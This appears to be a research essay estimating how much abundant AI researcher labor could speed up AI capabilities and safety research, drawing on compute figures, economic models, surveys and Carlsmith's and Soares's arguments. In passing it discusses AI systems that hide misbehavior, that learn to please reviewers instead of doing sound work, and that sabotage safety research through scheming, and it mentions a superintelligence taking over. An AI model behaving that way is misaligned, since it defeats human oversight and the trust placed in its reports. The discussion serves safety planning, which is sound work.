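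Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year, across benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, chips that could run 100,000 researcher-equivalents at the start of a window could run a million about eleven months later. Cotra's and Greenblatt's figures could therefore describe the start and end of the same year. However, the price of research may not fall as fast as the price of benchmark answers.

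### Growth during the window

The number of chips would also grow. OpenAI expects its data centers to draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. They drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so OpenAI is planning for at least a fivefold increase in about two years, not counting any improvement in chip performance.

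MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate the growth of AI cognitive labor by combining growth in chips with cheaper and more capable models. They estimate that it grows roughly 25-fold a year, more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. They expect this to continue past the point where AI matches human abilities. This growth barely affects research while AI labor is a tiny part of the total, but once AI labor equals human labor, the total grows at nearly the AI rate.

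Because of this growth, the starting headcount is a poor guide to the labor supplied over a short window. If a company began with a million researcher-equivalents and the number grew at a constant percentage rate to 25 million over twelve months, the average would be about 7.5 million, and half of all the labor would arrive in the last eleven weeks. The growth rate itself is uncertain, because estimating it means converting smarter models into larger amounts of labor, using the same uncertain exchange rate, and extending trends from years when companies kept adding chips.

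### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

These are all estimates of what companies could run. Anthropic has published a count of agents it actually runs. An agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

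That number is probably limited less by the chips needed to run the agents than by the number of tasks worth giving them, the number of people available to direct them, and the computing power for the experiments they start. In the calculation above, one H100 equivalent runs about 19 copies, so 30,000 agents would need about 1,600 H100 equivalents. Anthropic used about 1.19 million at the end of 2025. Its internal models may be much larger than GPT-5 and their contexts much longer, but even if the agents needed 100 times as many chips, they would take up only about 13% of that stock.

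If each agent counted as one copy in the formula, with the same speed and hours and a quality of 1, then 30,000 agents would amount to about 76,000 researcher-equivalents. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the frontier AI companies at roughly 10,000 in 2025, and not all of them do research. Anthropic would then have added several times the industry's entire workforce to its own. Yet METR estimates that Anthropic's progress only about doubled. The parallelization penalty could explain some of the difference. The rest arises because a running agent is not equivalent to a working researcher.

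An agent counts as running while it waits for a test to finish. Several agents may work on one task, with some checking the others or trying different approaches, and people discard some of the results. Many agents do jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as running a minor check a hundred times. Most also depend on a person to choose the task and judge the result, so part of their output comes from that person's labor.

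Staff reports of productivity gains give a rough idea of how many agents equal one researcher. Suppose that 1,000 people (an invented number) at Anthropic direct the 30,000 agents. If all of them had the 12-fold productivity gain that users of Anthropic's best internal model reported to METR, the agents would add 11,000 researcher-equivalents, or about one for every three agents. If the gain were instead 1.4x to 2x, as technical workers reported in the earlier METR survey, the agents would add 400 to 1,000, or one for every 30 to 75 agents. The people in the earlier survey used weaker models, and the users at Anthropic may be overestimating their gains, so the true rate could lie anywhere between these figures.

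Anthropic's other measure, the R&D Automation Index, tracks how much of its research Claude does and how independently. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its own work from internal records such as Slack messages. Mint reports that the share Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

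The index is a better sign of rising quality than the number of agents, but it does not give a headcount either. If a team that used to do 100 tasks gives agents 35 extra ones that were never worth a person's time, AI leads 26% of the 135 tasks without having taken over any of the original 100. The index can also jump when a modest improvement moves many similar tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months therefore does not mean that AI supplied 26% of the labor, but it does suggest that the quality term in the formula is changing quickly.

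### Where the unit breaks down

Multiplying by quality assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which is only sometimes true. If a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, which is useful if somebody can pick out the right answer. If its chance is zero, more attempts won't help. Epoch AI points out that people can do many tasks that current AI systems fail at however much computing power they use. No number of these systems is equivalent to one researcher on such a task, so a company could have millions of researcher-equivalents for writing code and none for the most important problem.

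Copies of one model also make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses one flaw in five. Ten human reviewers with fully independent errors would all miss the same flaw about once in ten million cases, while ten copies with identical errors would all miss it one time in five, the same as a single copy. In practice, people's errors aren't fully independent and copies' errors aren't identical, and a company can make the errors less alike by varying the instructions or mixing models from different developers. But those models learn from much of the same text, and their shared blind spots do the most damage when a safety team relies on them to find faults in a closely related model.

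Copying has an advantage too, since a company can copy its best researcher instead of hiring the next best. Davidson told Transformer that only "double digits" of top human researchers may be behind the biggest AI innovations today. If there are 50 of them, Greenblatt's 20,000 would increase the scarcest kind of labor 400-fold, even before accounting for their speed. Epoch AI adds that copies could pool what they learn on the job, which human staff do slowly and incompletely. So a headcount can underestimate AI labor as well as overestimate it, and it can't measure the labor of systems that can do what no number of people could.

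### Competition for the chips

The fifth of computing power that Greenblatt assigns to AI workers has to be taken from other uses. When he gave the interview, he thought OpenAI used about a quarter of its computing power to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for big training runs. Epoch AI has since estimated that research and development took about half in 2025 and inference the other half. Greenblatt expects that once AI workers greatly speed up research, they will displace customers almost entirely and drive up the price of computing power.

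The price would not deter a company that believed in the result. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100 equivalent per hour in 2024. At that price, 350,000 of them would cost about $6 billion a year, compared with the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on computing power in 2026. The $6 billion comes to $6,000 a year per researcher-equivalent if there are a million of them, or $60,000 if there are only 100,000, which is still well below what a top researcher earns.

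A company would find it harder to stop serving customers than Greenblatt's split suggests, because their payments help cover the rent on its chips. If it did stop, investors would have to replace that revenue. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes a less drastic response to a shortage of inference capacity, in which everyday users move to smaller models that soon improve enough to match today's best ones. That would free some chips for AI researchers without cutting off the revenue.

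Experiments are the more serious competing use of compute, because the AI researchers would need to run them too. The five largest developers together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of that went to experiments, their roughly 10,000 employees had about 300 each. Under Greenblatt's split, a million AI researchers at OpenAI would share three fifths of 1.74 million H100 equivalents for experiments, or about one each.

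## How much faster does research go when labor becomes abundant?

AI researchers could outnumber the human staff of the frontier companies by a hundred to one or more, but research would speed up by much less because of the parallelization penalty and the shortage of chips for experiments.

### More researchers side by side

Economists write the parallelization penalty as a power of the amount of labor:

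rate of progress ∝ labor^λ

Here λ (lambda) is a number below 1. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times the labor gives about 32 times the progress. At 0.4 it gives 16 times, and at 0.3 it gives 8 times.

Nobody has a good measurement of λ for AI research. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use roughly 0.7 for a company growing from 800 researchers to 4,000 and 0.3 for one growing from 4,000 to 200,000, because the penalty grows with staff size. In the discussion of *Slow corporations*, one participant said 0.4 was about the lowest value they had heard of and thought it came from studies of software engineering. Another worried that 1,000 AI research groups might reach the same 20 insights 50 times over, which is more likely if they all run on one model.

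The penalty applies to the number of copies and not to their speed. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast can still build each thought on the one before, so the formula becomes

rate of progress ∝ speed × copies^λ

Suppose AI systems replace a field of 1,000 human researchers and supply a thousand times the labor, and research speed grows with the number of researchers raised to the power λ = 0.4. A million copies working at human speed make research 16 times faster. If there are instead 20,000 copies, each working at 50 times human speed, research goes 50 × 20^0.4, or about 166, times faster. Both workforces amount to a million researcher-equivalents, so that total alone is a poor guide to progress. The 166-fold figure is too high if research has to wait for experiments, since thinking faster doesn't make them finish sooner.

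### When experiments run short

The usual way to model a compute bottleneck is a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

research effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labor^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one replaces the other. If researchers become 1% cheaper relative to compute, a cost-minimizing company will use σ% more researchers per chip. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more researchers can make up for missing chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips speeds up research only up to a limit.

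The table multiplies labor by 1,000 and keeps the chips fixed, with equal weights and no parallelization penalty.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330x | none |
| 1 | 32x | none |
| 0.8 | 8x | 16x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x |

The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight on compute. At an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling is 1/γ, so research could go up to 10 times as fast in a field where compute has a weight of 0.1, compared with twice as fast where the weight is 0.5.

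Human labor can be the bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Cheaper AI puts more copies to work on the tasks AI already does, while more capable AI shrinks the share left to humans. Shrinking that share matters because the human tasks limit the overall speedup. If a tenth of the work still goes at human speed and the rest goes 100 times faster, the whole goes about 9 times faster, and no amount of cheap AI labor can bring it past 10.

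### What AI companies' spending implies

Earlier models had to assume a value for the elasticity. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, set it to 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. As compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more compute per researcher. The elasticity is the slope of compute per researcher against the price of researchers relative to compute, with both on logarithmic scales.

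Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. That would make a compute bottleneck a minor problem. But larger models may need larger experiments, so they also tried a version in which the scarce input is the number of experiments near the scale of the company's biggest models, and got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

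The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive relative to wages as the models grew. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on both. For compute, this is what one would expect if it can replace researchers. Spending a larger share on experiments even as they became more expensive suggests that companies had no good replacement for them.

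The data are too thin to settle which version is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024, one dollar on research compute for every three on training, and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption. The near-zero result therefore mostly reflects that headcount, for a given amount of training compute, did not respond to relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, nearly the reverse of the assumed ratio. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed the same for ten years, but nobody knows whether it did.

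Labor's share of spending allows a cruder estimate. If a company minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company adds 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researcher salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labor's share stayed at a third, a thousand times the labor would give 1,000^(1/3), or 10, times the research effort. However, the share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution is 1, which is disputed.

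Even if the stock of chips stays fixed, the compute bottleneck could loosen during the window, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many experiments of a given quality. It would not loosen if researchers kept making their experiments larger. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

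### The slow-corporation argument

Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question by imagining three companies that each have 10 million H100-years of compute to spend:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | none above today's median | like a frontier company today | all world-class |

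AutomatedCorp represents an AI company with 200,000 automated researchers that think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in each calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should bring a similar gain. Greenblatt puts that gain at 10x or more, with a best guess of 20x. By the same reasoning, anyone who expects automation to barely speed up research should also expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

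The production function offers a way to test this. With the exponents above, SlowCorp has about 155 times less effective labor than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp about 160 times more, leaving quality aside. If compute and labor have equal weight at NormalCorp, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3x slower | 55x faster |
| 1 | 12x slower | 13x faster |
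| 0.8 | 26x slower | 6x faster |
| 0.5 | 78x slower | 2x faster |

The two steps match only when the elasticity is about 1. Below that, SlowCorp can be very slow while AutomatedCorp gains little, because extra labor helps a company short of labor much more than one short of chips. So a reader can accept the claim about SlowCorp and still expect AutomatedCorp to speed up by only 2x.

Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection and compare it to a farm where losing most of the water ruins the wheat but extra water hardly helps. They doubt that AI companies are at such a point, since research compute has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 and the field never passed through a narrow range where labor and compute were in balance. They also imagine aliens 50 times slower than humans, who could make the same argument about their own research. Unless people have a specific reason to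 think that returns to labor run out just above the human level, they should expect the next step up to help about as much as the last one.

In the discussion of the post, a critic replied that the scarce input might be frontier-scale experiments, whose number did not grow with compute. One answer was that the AI researchers could aim for smaller models, perhaps using a thousandth of the training compute, to run many more experiments. That reduction would be equivalent to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The critic agreed that this might work but doubted that small models could have taught researchers much about reasoning or tool use. Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher but methods designed for a completely different ratio of compute to researchers. Part of its imagined slowness comes from this mismatch, and a company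 that had always worked under such conditions would do better.

The argument works best against people who dismiss automation without saying what would hold it back, and much less well against someone who names compute as the limit. The 20x figure is therefore better read as the estimate if compute turns out to be only a mild limit.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Researchers who run such experiments mostly gave lower numbers. In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times the labor. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

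| Researcher | Progress that normally takes | Would take | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5x |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2x to 2.5x |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3x |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10x |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5x to 3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3x |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5x to 10x |

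Forethought summarizes the range of estimates as 2 to 20 times faster and stresses how uncertain the researchers were. Only one estimated a speedup of more than 10 times. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

The researchers Forethought consulted disagreed most about how much more an AI researcher could learn from the same chips. One thought the experimental part of a project would go 5% faster if no experiment ever had a bug, while two others said 2 to 5 times faster. Estimates of the speedup from moving experiments to a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to 10 times faster. Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts and considers them most representative of people who expect fairly fast progress. They also answered before AI agents were doing much research, so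 they had little experience to base their estimates on.

The estimates are easier to compare when each speedup is written as the increase in labor raised to an exponent, which covers both the parallelization penalty and the compute bottleneck. A 2x speedup from 900 times the labor implies an exponent of 0.10, and a 20x speedup from the same increase implies 0.44. Greenblatt's 20x from 2,500 times the labor implies 0.38, or less if having better staff counts as extra labor. At these exponents, 1,000 times the labor would speed up research by between 2x and 21x.

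METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked survey participants how likely a 3x acceleration was, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress in effective compute, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. The median probability was 20% among 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and 8% among 10 "superforecasters", people with strong records on general forecasting questions.

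When the forecasters assumed that AI systems would beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Yet the experts thought a 3x acceleration more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. This suggests they doubted that month-long projects cover the whole job. The survey had 18 participants, some of whom seem to have understood the questions differently, so it is more useful for showing where people disagree than for its exact percentages.

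### What people have measured so far

METR's 2025 randomized trial is the most rigorous measurement, but also one of the oldest. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, which shows how far people can misjudge their own speed. The trial measured time per task with tools from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about the agents of late 2026. When METR tried to repeat it, some programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which makes the newer results hard to interpret.

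Output at Anthropic has grown much more than the pace of progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Users of its best internal model put their productivity gain at about 12x. Yet METR found that Anthropic's progress was only 1.9 times as fast as before, and in September Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

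These figures can all be right, because each measures a different stage of the work. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 8 times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the researcher gets through 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8 times as much work. If research effort grows with the square root of labor, progress speeds up by only a third. The gain could be smaller if the extra code is longer than it needs to be, or if researchers use the saved time to try ideas that were not worth trying before. It could be larger if AI also helps researchers choose better experiments.

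Benchmarks show the same unevenness. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat humans given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Optimization problems come with a score that a system can keep improving, but much research has no such score.

The best current estimate of how labor affects progress is Cotra's calculation that researchers' labor must speed up roughly tenfold to double overall progress. That implies an exponent of 0.30, which is within the range from the interviews and close to the one-third from salary costs. At that exponent, a thousand times the labor would make AI research 8 times faster. None of these numbers is solid, and a compute bottleneck would lower the exponent as labor grew. Still, given these estimates, speedups in the single digits or low tens are a better starting point for planning than speedups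 in the hundreds.

### Does safety research need less compute?

All of these estimates concern AI research in general, most of which aims to make systems more capable. Safety research could speed up more if it depends less on large experiments. Forethought's interviewees thought abundant labor would help small experiments most, because the time needed to write code is their main constraint. One said that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, uses little compute and is limited by talent instead. Prompting models in new ways and building tools around them are similar. Much safety research is this kind of work, because researchers can study an existing model instead of training a new one. Theoretical work may need almost no compute.

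Abundant labor could speed up safety research much more than capabilities research if safety research depends less on compute. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 0.5, labor grows a thousandfold in both fields, and compute has a weight of 0.5 in capabilities research and 0.1 in safety research. Capabilities research then goes twice as fast and safety research about 10 times as fast. If AI development has six years of ordinary progress to cover before the window closes, it covers them in three calendar years. Safety research gains about 30 effective years in that time, compared with 6 if it sped up only as much as capabilities research. This kind of compute bottleneck would help safety because it would lengthen the window without slowing safety work much.

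However, some safety problems appear only in the most capable models. One of Forethought's interviewees cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team with only small models could have concluded that the method was useless. If researchers have to test each safety method on the newest systems, or train several versions of a large model to compare them, they need the same scarce chips as everyone else in the company.

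Safety research may also be harder to speed up for reasons unrelated to compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because AI systems may hide their misbehavior. A system that improves its work by trial and error needs a reliable score, and with a misleading one it could make fast progress toward the wrong result. The paper also notes that it is unclear whether AI has raised productivity more or less in safety teams than in others, and recommends that companies compare the two in staff surveys and in tests of how well AI does each kind of research. Until companies publish such comparisons, it is reasonable to assume that experimental safety work on existing models speeds up as much as AI development, but no data support that assumption.

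## Would conceptual safety problems speed up less than empirical ones?

The assumption that safety research speeds up as much as AI development is most plausible for experiments on existing models. It is less plausible for problems that no experiment can settle, such as which ways of losing control of AI are most important to guard against, or whether a company's argument that its next system will be safe is sound. If AI systems help much less with these problems, the period just before transformative AI could yield many effective years of experiments and still leave the problems unsolved.

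### Three ways of checking research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. The easiest kind to check has a number to improve, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word of a text. Researchers can see directly whether a new training method lowers that error. Much capabilities research works this way, and so does some safety research. For example, a team can measure how often a model cheats on its tests or flatters its users, then try to lower that rate.

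Normal experimental science has no single score for judging work. Biologists and physicists use judgment to decide whether an experiment was well designed, what its result means and what to try next. But others can usually test an interpretation's predictions, and they can check a mathematical argument step by step. Carlsmith thinks these two methods explain why scientists have made so much progress and so often come to agree. He counts much of current alignment research as this kind of science, including most experiments on what happens inside a model.

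In conceptual research, people can evaluate a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where disagreements can last for generations. Conceptual safety research includes descriptions of how AI could cause a catastrophe, overall strategies, and proposals for methods that nobody can test yet. Its record so far is not encouraging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has complained that people argued for ten years about whether he or Paul Christiano was right about alignment and could not settle it, even though both men were honest.

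Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how it can be checked, not on how much abstract thought it takes. Carlsmith does not count relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a major conceptual advance, because physicists could test it. A problem can also become testable over time. Researchers once discussed deception by AI systems only in theory, but models are now capable enough that researchers can run experiments on it.

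Research that is easier to check should speed up more because people can automate it better. A developer who can score answers can train a system on the scores or, without further training, try different instructions and tools and keep whatever works. When the scores are unreliable, the same process produces work that only looks good to the reviewer. On some questions, the reviewer may be unable to judge the answer.

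Carlsmith is not certain that conceptual research will be harder to automate. It doesn't have to wait for experiments to finish, and he already finds AI systems better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But he is most worried about conceptual research when it comes to evaluation difficulties holding back automated safety work.

### Does ordinary science depend on conceptual work?

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that conceptual work is also essential to normal science, where people often overlook it. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The reader believes that the lower figure comes from measuring how fast the chemical disappears from the gap between two cells and assuming that the cells reabsorb it. If most of it drifts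 out of the gap instead, the experiment doesn't measure how long reabsorption takes.

A scientist who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and perhaps conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. Finding the mistake requires asking whether the experiment measures what the researchers think it measures. The reader expects that some experimental alignment research already contains such errors.

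Carlsmith agrees that good science takes a lot of conceptual thinking, but he replies that once somebody suggests that the chemical drifts away, biologists can probably test this. He adds that companies want AI systems to do biology and other sciences, so they have a commercial reason to make them good at noticing such things.

The reader replied that a person can check a flaw an AI system points out, but can't check the system's assurance that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought the same was true of capabilities research, where a company never learns which better designs its AI researchers failed to suggest. The two ended up nearly agreeing, as the reader accepted that a training method too weak to produce good conceptual work would probably not produce good science either, so AI development would suffer from the same weakness.

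This means safety research wouldn't be the only field with the problem, but the problem may not be equally serious in every field. A company may lose control of its system if it overlooks a flaw in a safety argument, but it loses some efficiency if it overlooks a better design. Another reader pointed out that people can eventually use revenue and chip production to judge whether capabilities research has worked, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgment to the end. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

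A third reader doubted that commercial pressure would produce better ways of judging AI work. Suppose an investor gives an AI system $100,000 and promises a reward if the system turns it into $1 billion and a further year of checks finds no wrongdoing. The investor never has to judge the system's plans in advance. Businesses can often wait for results, but nobody can safely wait to see whether a superintelligence takes over. The example is extreme because it assumes a very capable system that cannot yet cheat its owner, but it shows how companies could automate much profitable work without learning to evaluate conceptual safety research.

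### Using experiments to automate the rest

Carlsmith is optimistic mainly because people could automate experimental alignment research first, then use it to improve the methods they need for checking conceptual work. Automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge work that they can't judge well alone. In one version, two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Automated researchers could also do far more interpretability work, which studies a model's internal workings and might reveal whether a system is trying to give an honest answer.

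They could also study how training carries over to harder problems. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that a system trained on the problems they can check will also do well at level 3.

Another reader noted that the evidence may be misleading. A system that has learned to do good alignment research and one that has learned to please human reviewers could get the same scores on levels 1 and 2 and differ only on level 3, where nobody can tell them apart. Researchers could look for the difference by testing both systems on problems whose answers the researchers know but the reviewers don't. Carlsmith concedes that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, because people agree on so few answers.

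How much this matters depends on when people need the conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first trustworthy AI alignment researchers without major conceptual advances beyond what experiments can test, but he assumes that building a safe superintelligence will require a lot of conceptual research.

Doing the experimental work first uses up part of the window. Suppose the window lasts a year and AI systems can speed up conceptual research 10x once people have good ways of checking it. If developing the checks takes six months, conceptual research gains 5 effective years in the time left. If it takes ten months, the gain is 1.7 years, so a four-month delay loses two thirds of the gain.

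### Research that has to happen in sequence

Some research may be slow even when people can check it, because each step depends on the one before. Steven Byrnes gives this reason in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* for not leaving safety research until powerful AI is nearly here. He thinks conceptual research is especially likely to take years of calendar time, and that persuading the wider field of its results could take years more. He cites a fuller version of the argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

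Soares illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, so a large enough field would finish that part in five years. The remaining 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish, even if people work on all four at once. If uncontrollable AI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer makes success impossible, even if the same work also completes the other 900 person-years.

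The 25 years reflect how Soares thinks fields replace their basic ideas. One generation builds up a subject around slightly wrong concepts. The next learns its technical skills from that work and is young enough to see the subject in a new way. If alignment needs three such rounds, a few years at the end will not be enough, however many people work on it. Soares does think some safety work can be done in parallel, such as many people studying the behavior of one AI system.

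Cotra made a similar point about AI researchers when speaking to 80,000 Hours. A hundred of them could search for the next insight at once, but they would still have to go through three or four steps in order because each insight is hard to reach without the one before.

Searching in parallel does shorten each step. Suppose (the numbers are again made up) that a lone researcher needs an average of ten years per step, one to absorb the last insight and nine to find the next. If a hundred researchers search independently, the first succeeds after about a month on average. Four steps then take about 4.4 years instead of 40. But even a million researchers would need four years, because each step still includes a year to absorb the last insight.

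Faster thinking is a better answer to Soares because it shortens each step. If AI researchers get through 50 years of thought in each calendar year, as Greenblatt and Lifland assume for AutomatedCorp, Soares's 25 years would take six months. To finish within a 12-month window, they would have to think at least 25 times as fast as people.

Nobody has yet shown such speeds in research. In the earlier calculation for GPT-5, a copy that wrote 50 tokens per second worked at 0.6 times human speed on software tasks, or about 2.5 times counting the hours when people are not at work. At the higher speed, 25 years of research would take ten. Companies can make each copy faster by giving it more computing power, and later models may need fewer tokens for the same work. But research may take more tokens, because it is harder than the tasks behind that estimate.

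The systems would also have to wait for people as little as possible. If AI researchers worked at 50x speed and the window were 12 months, only about six months of the 25 years (2%) could be human reading, discussion and decisions.

Some of Byrnes's reasons apply only to human researchers. He notes that a field can't grow quickly without hiring less able people or spending time on training, whereas a company can copy a trained AI researcher immediately. His point about persuasion still applies, because people take time to refine an argument, teach it and win over doubters. Byrnes suspects that ideas such as evolution and plate tectonics gained acceptance partly because some doubters died. During the window, a company's leaders might have only weeks to decide whether to believe an unfamiliar argument against their plans.

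It is also possible that safety doesn't need a deep theory before transformative AI arrives. One of Soares's readers suggested that practical know-how might be enough to make AI of roughly human ability safe, and that people could then use those systems to extend the know-how to the next generation. This fits Carlsmith's view that the first automated alignment researchers need no major conceptual advance. Soares's examples, such as general relativity, come from fields in which a new theory was the goal, so they are weak evidence about how much of AI safety needs one. The serial-time argument is strongest for the part of safety that does need new theory, and whether that part would speed up less depends mostly on how fast AI systems can think.

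### Which areas would speed up first?

The order in which research areas speed up could matter as much as the final speedups. If capabilities research became 10 times faster in 2030 and alignment research did so only in 2032, capabilities research would make 20 years' worth of progress in between, while alignment research would make two.

One forecaster tried to predict the order in which five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research would reach ten times today's pace with AI's help. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher rating means that AI can speed the area up more easily. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated the areas, and the forecaster combined all the ratings, giving the human ones more weight. Each area's score is the weighted average of its combined ratings on the seven factors.

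These are the weights, with the average rating for each group:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Low need for compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
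| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |

The next table gives the score of each area, and what it would be if one removed the compute factor:

| Research area | Score | Without the compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | 5.23 |
| AI control (getting safe work from untrusted systems) | 5.78 | 4.82 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 4.57 |
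| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | 3.94 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.60 |
| *Average* | *5.21* | *4.03* |
| **Capabilities** | | |
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act) | 7.35 | 7.65 |
| Training efficiency | 7.09 | 7.84 |
| Data generation | 6.22 | 7.18 |
| Post-training methods | 6.21 | 6.96 |
| Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 | 6.70 |
| *Average* | *6.45* | *7.27* |

Agent scaffolding and training efficiency rank highest, and alignment theory ranks lowest. Pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, is the only capabilities area that scores below any safety area, because its experiments need a lot of compute.

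The two factors with the largest effects nearly cancel out. Clearer feedback gives capabilities research an advantage of 1.18 points, and its greater need for compute reduces that by 1.05. Most of the 1.24-point gap between the averages therefore comes from the other factors, mainly the larger share of engineering in capabilities research (0.38 points), its lower risk of sabotage (0.34) and companies' stronger incentive to automate it (0.30). Without the compute factor, the gap would be 3.23 points. The two averages would be equal if the compute factor had a weight of about 5.4, more than twice its actual weight.

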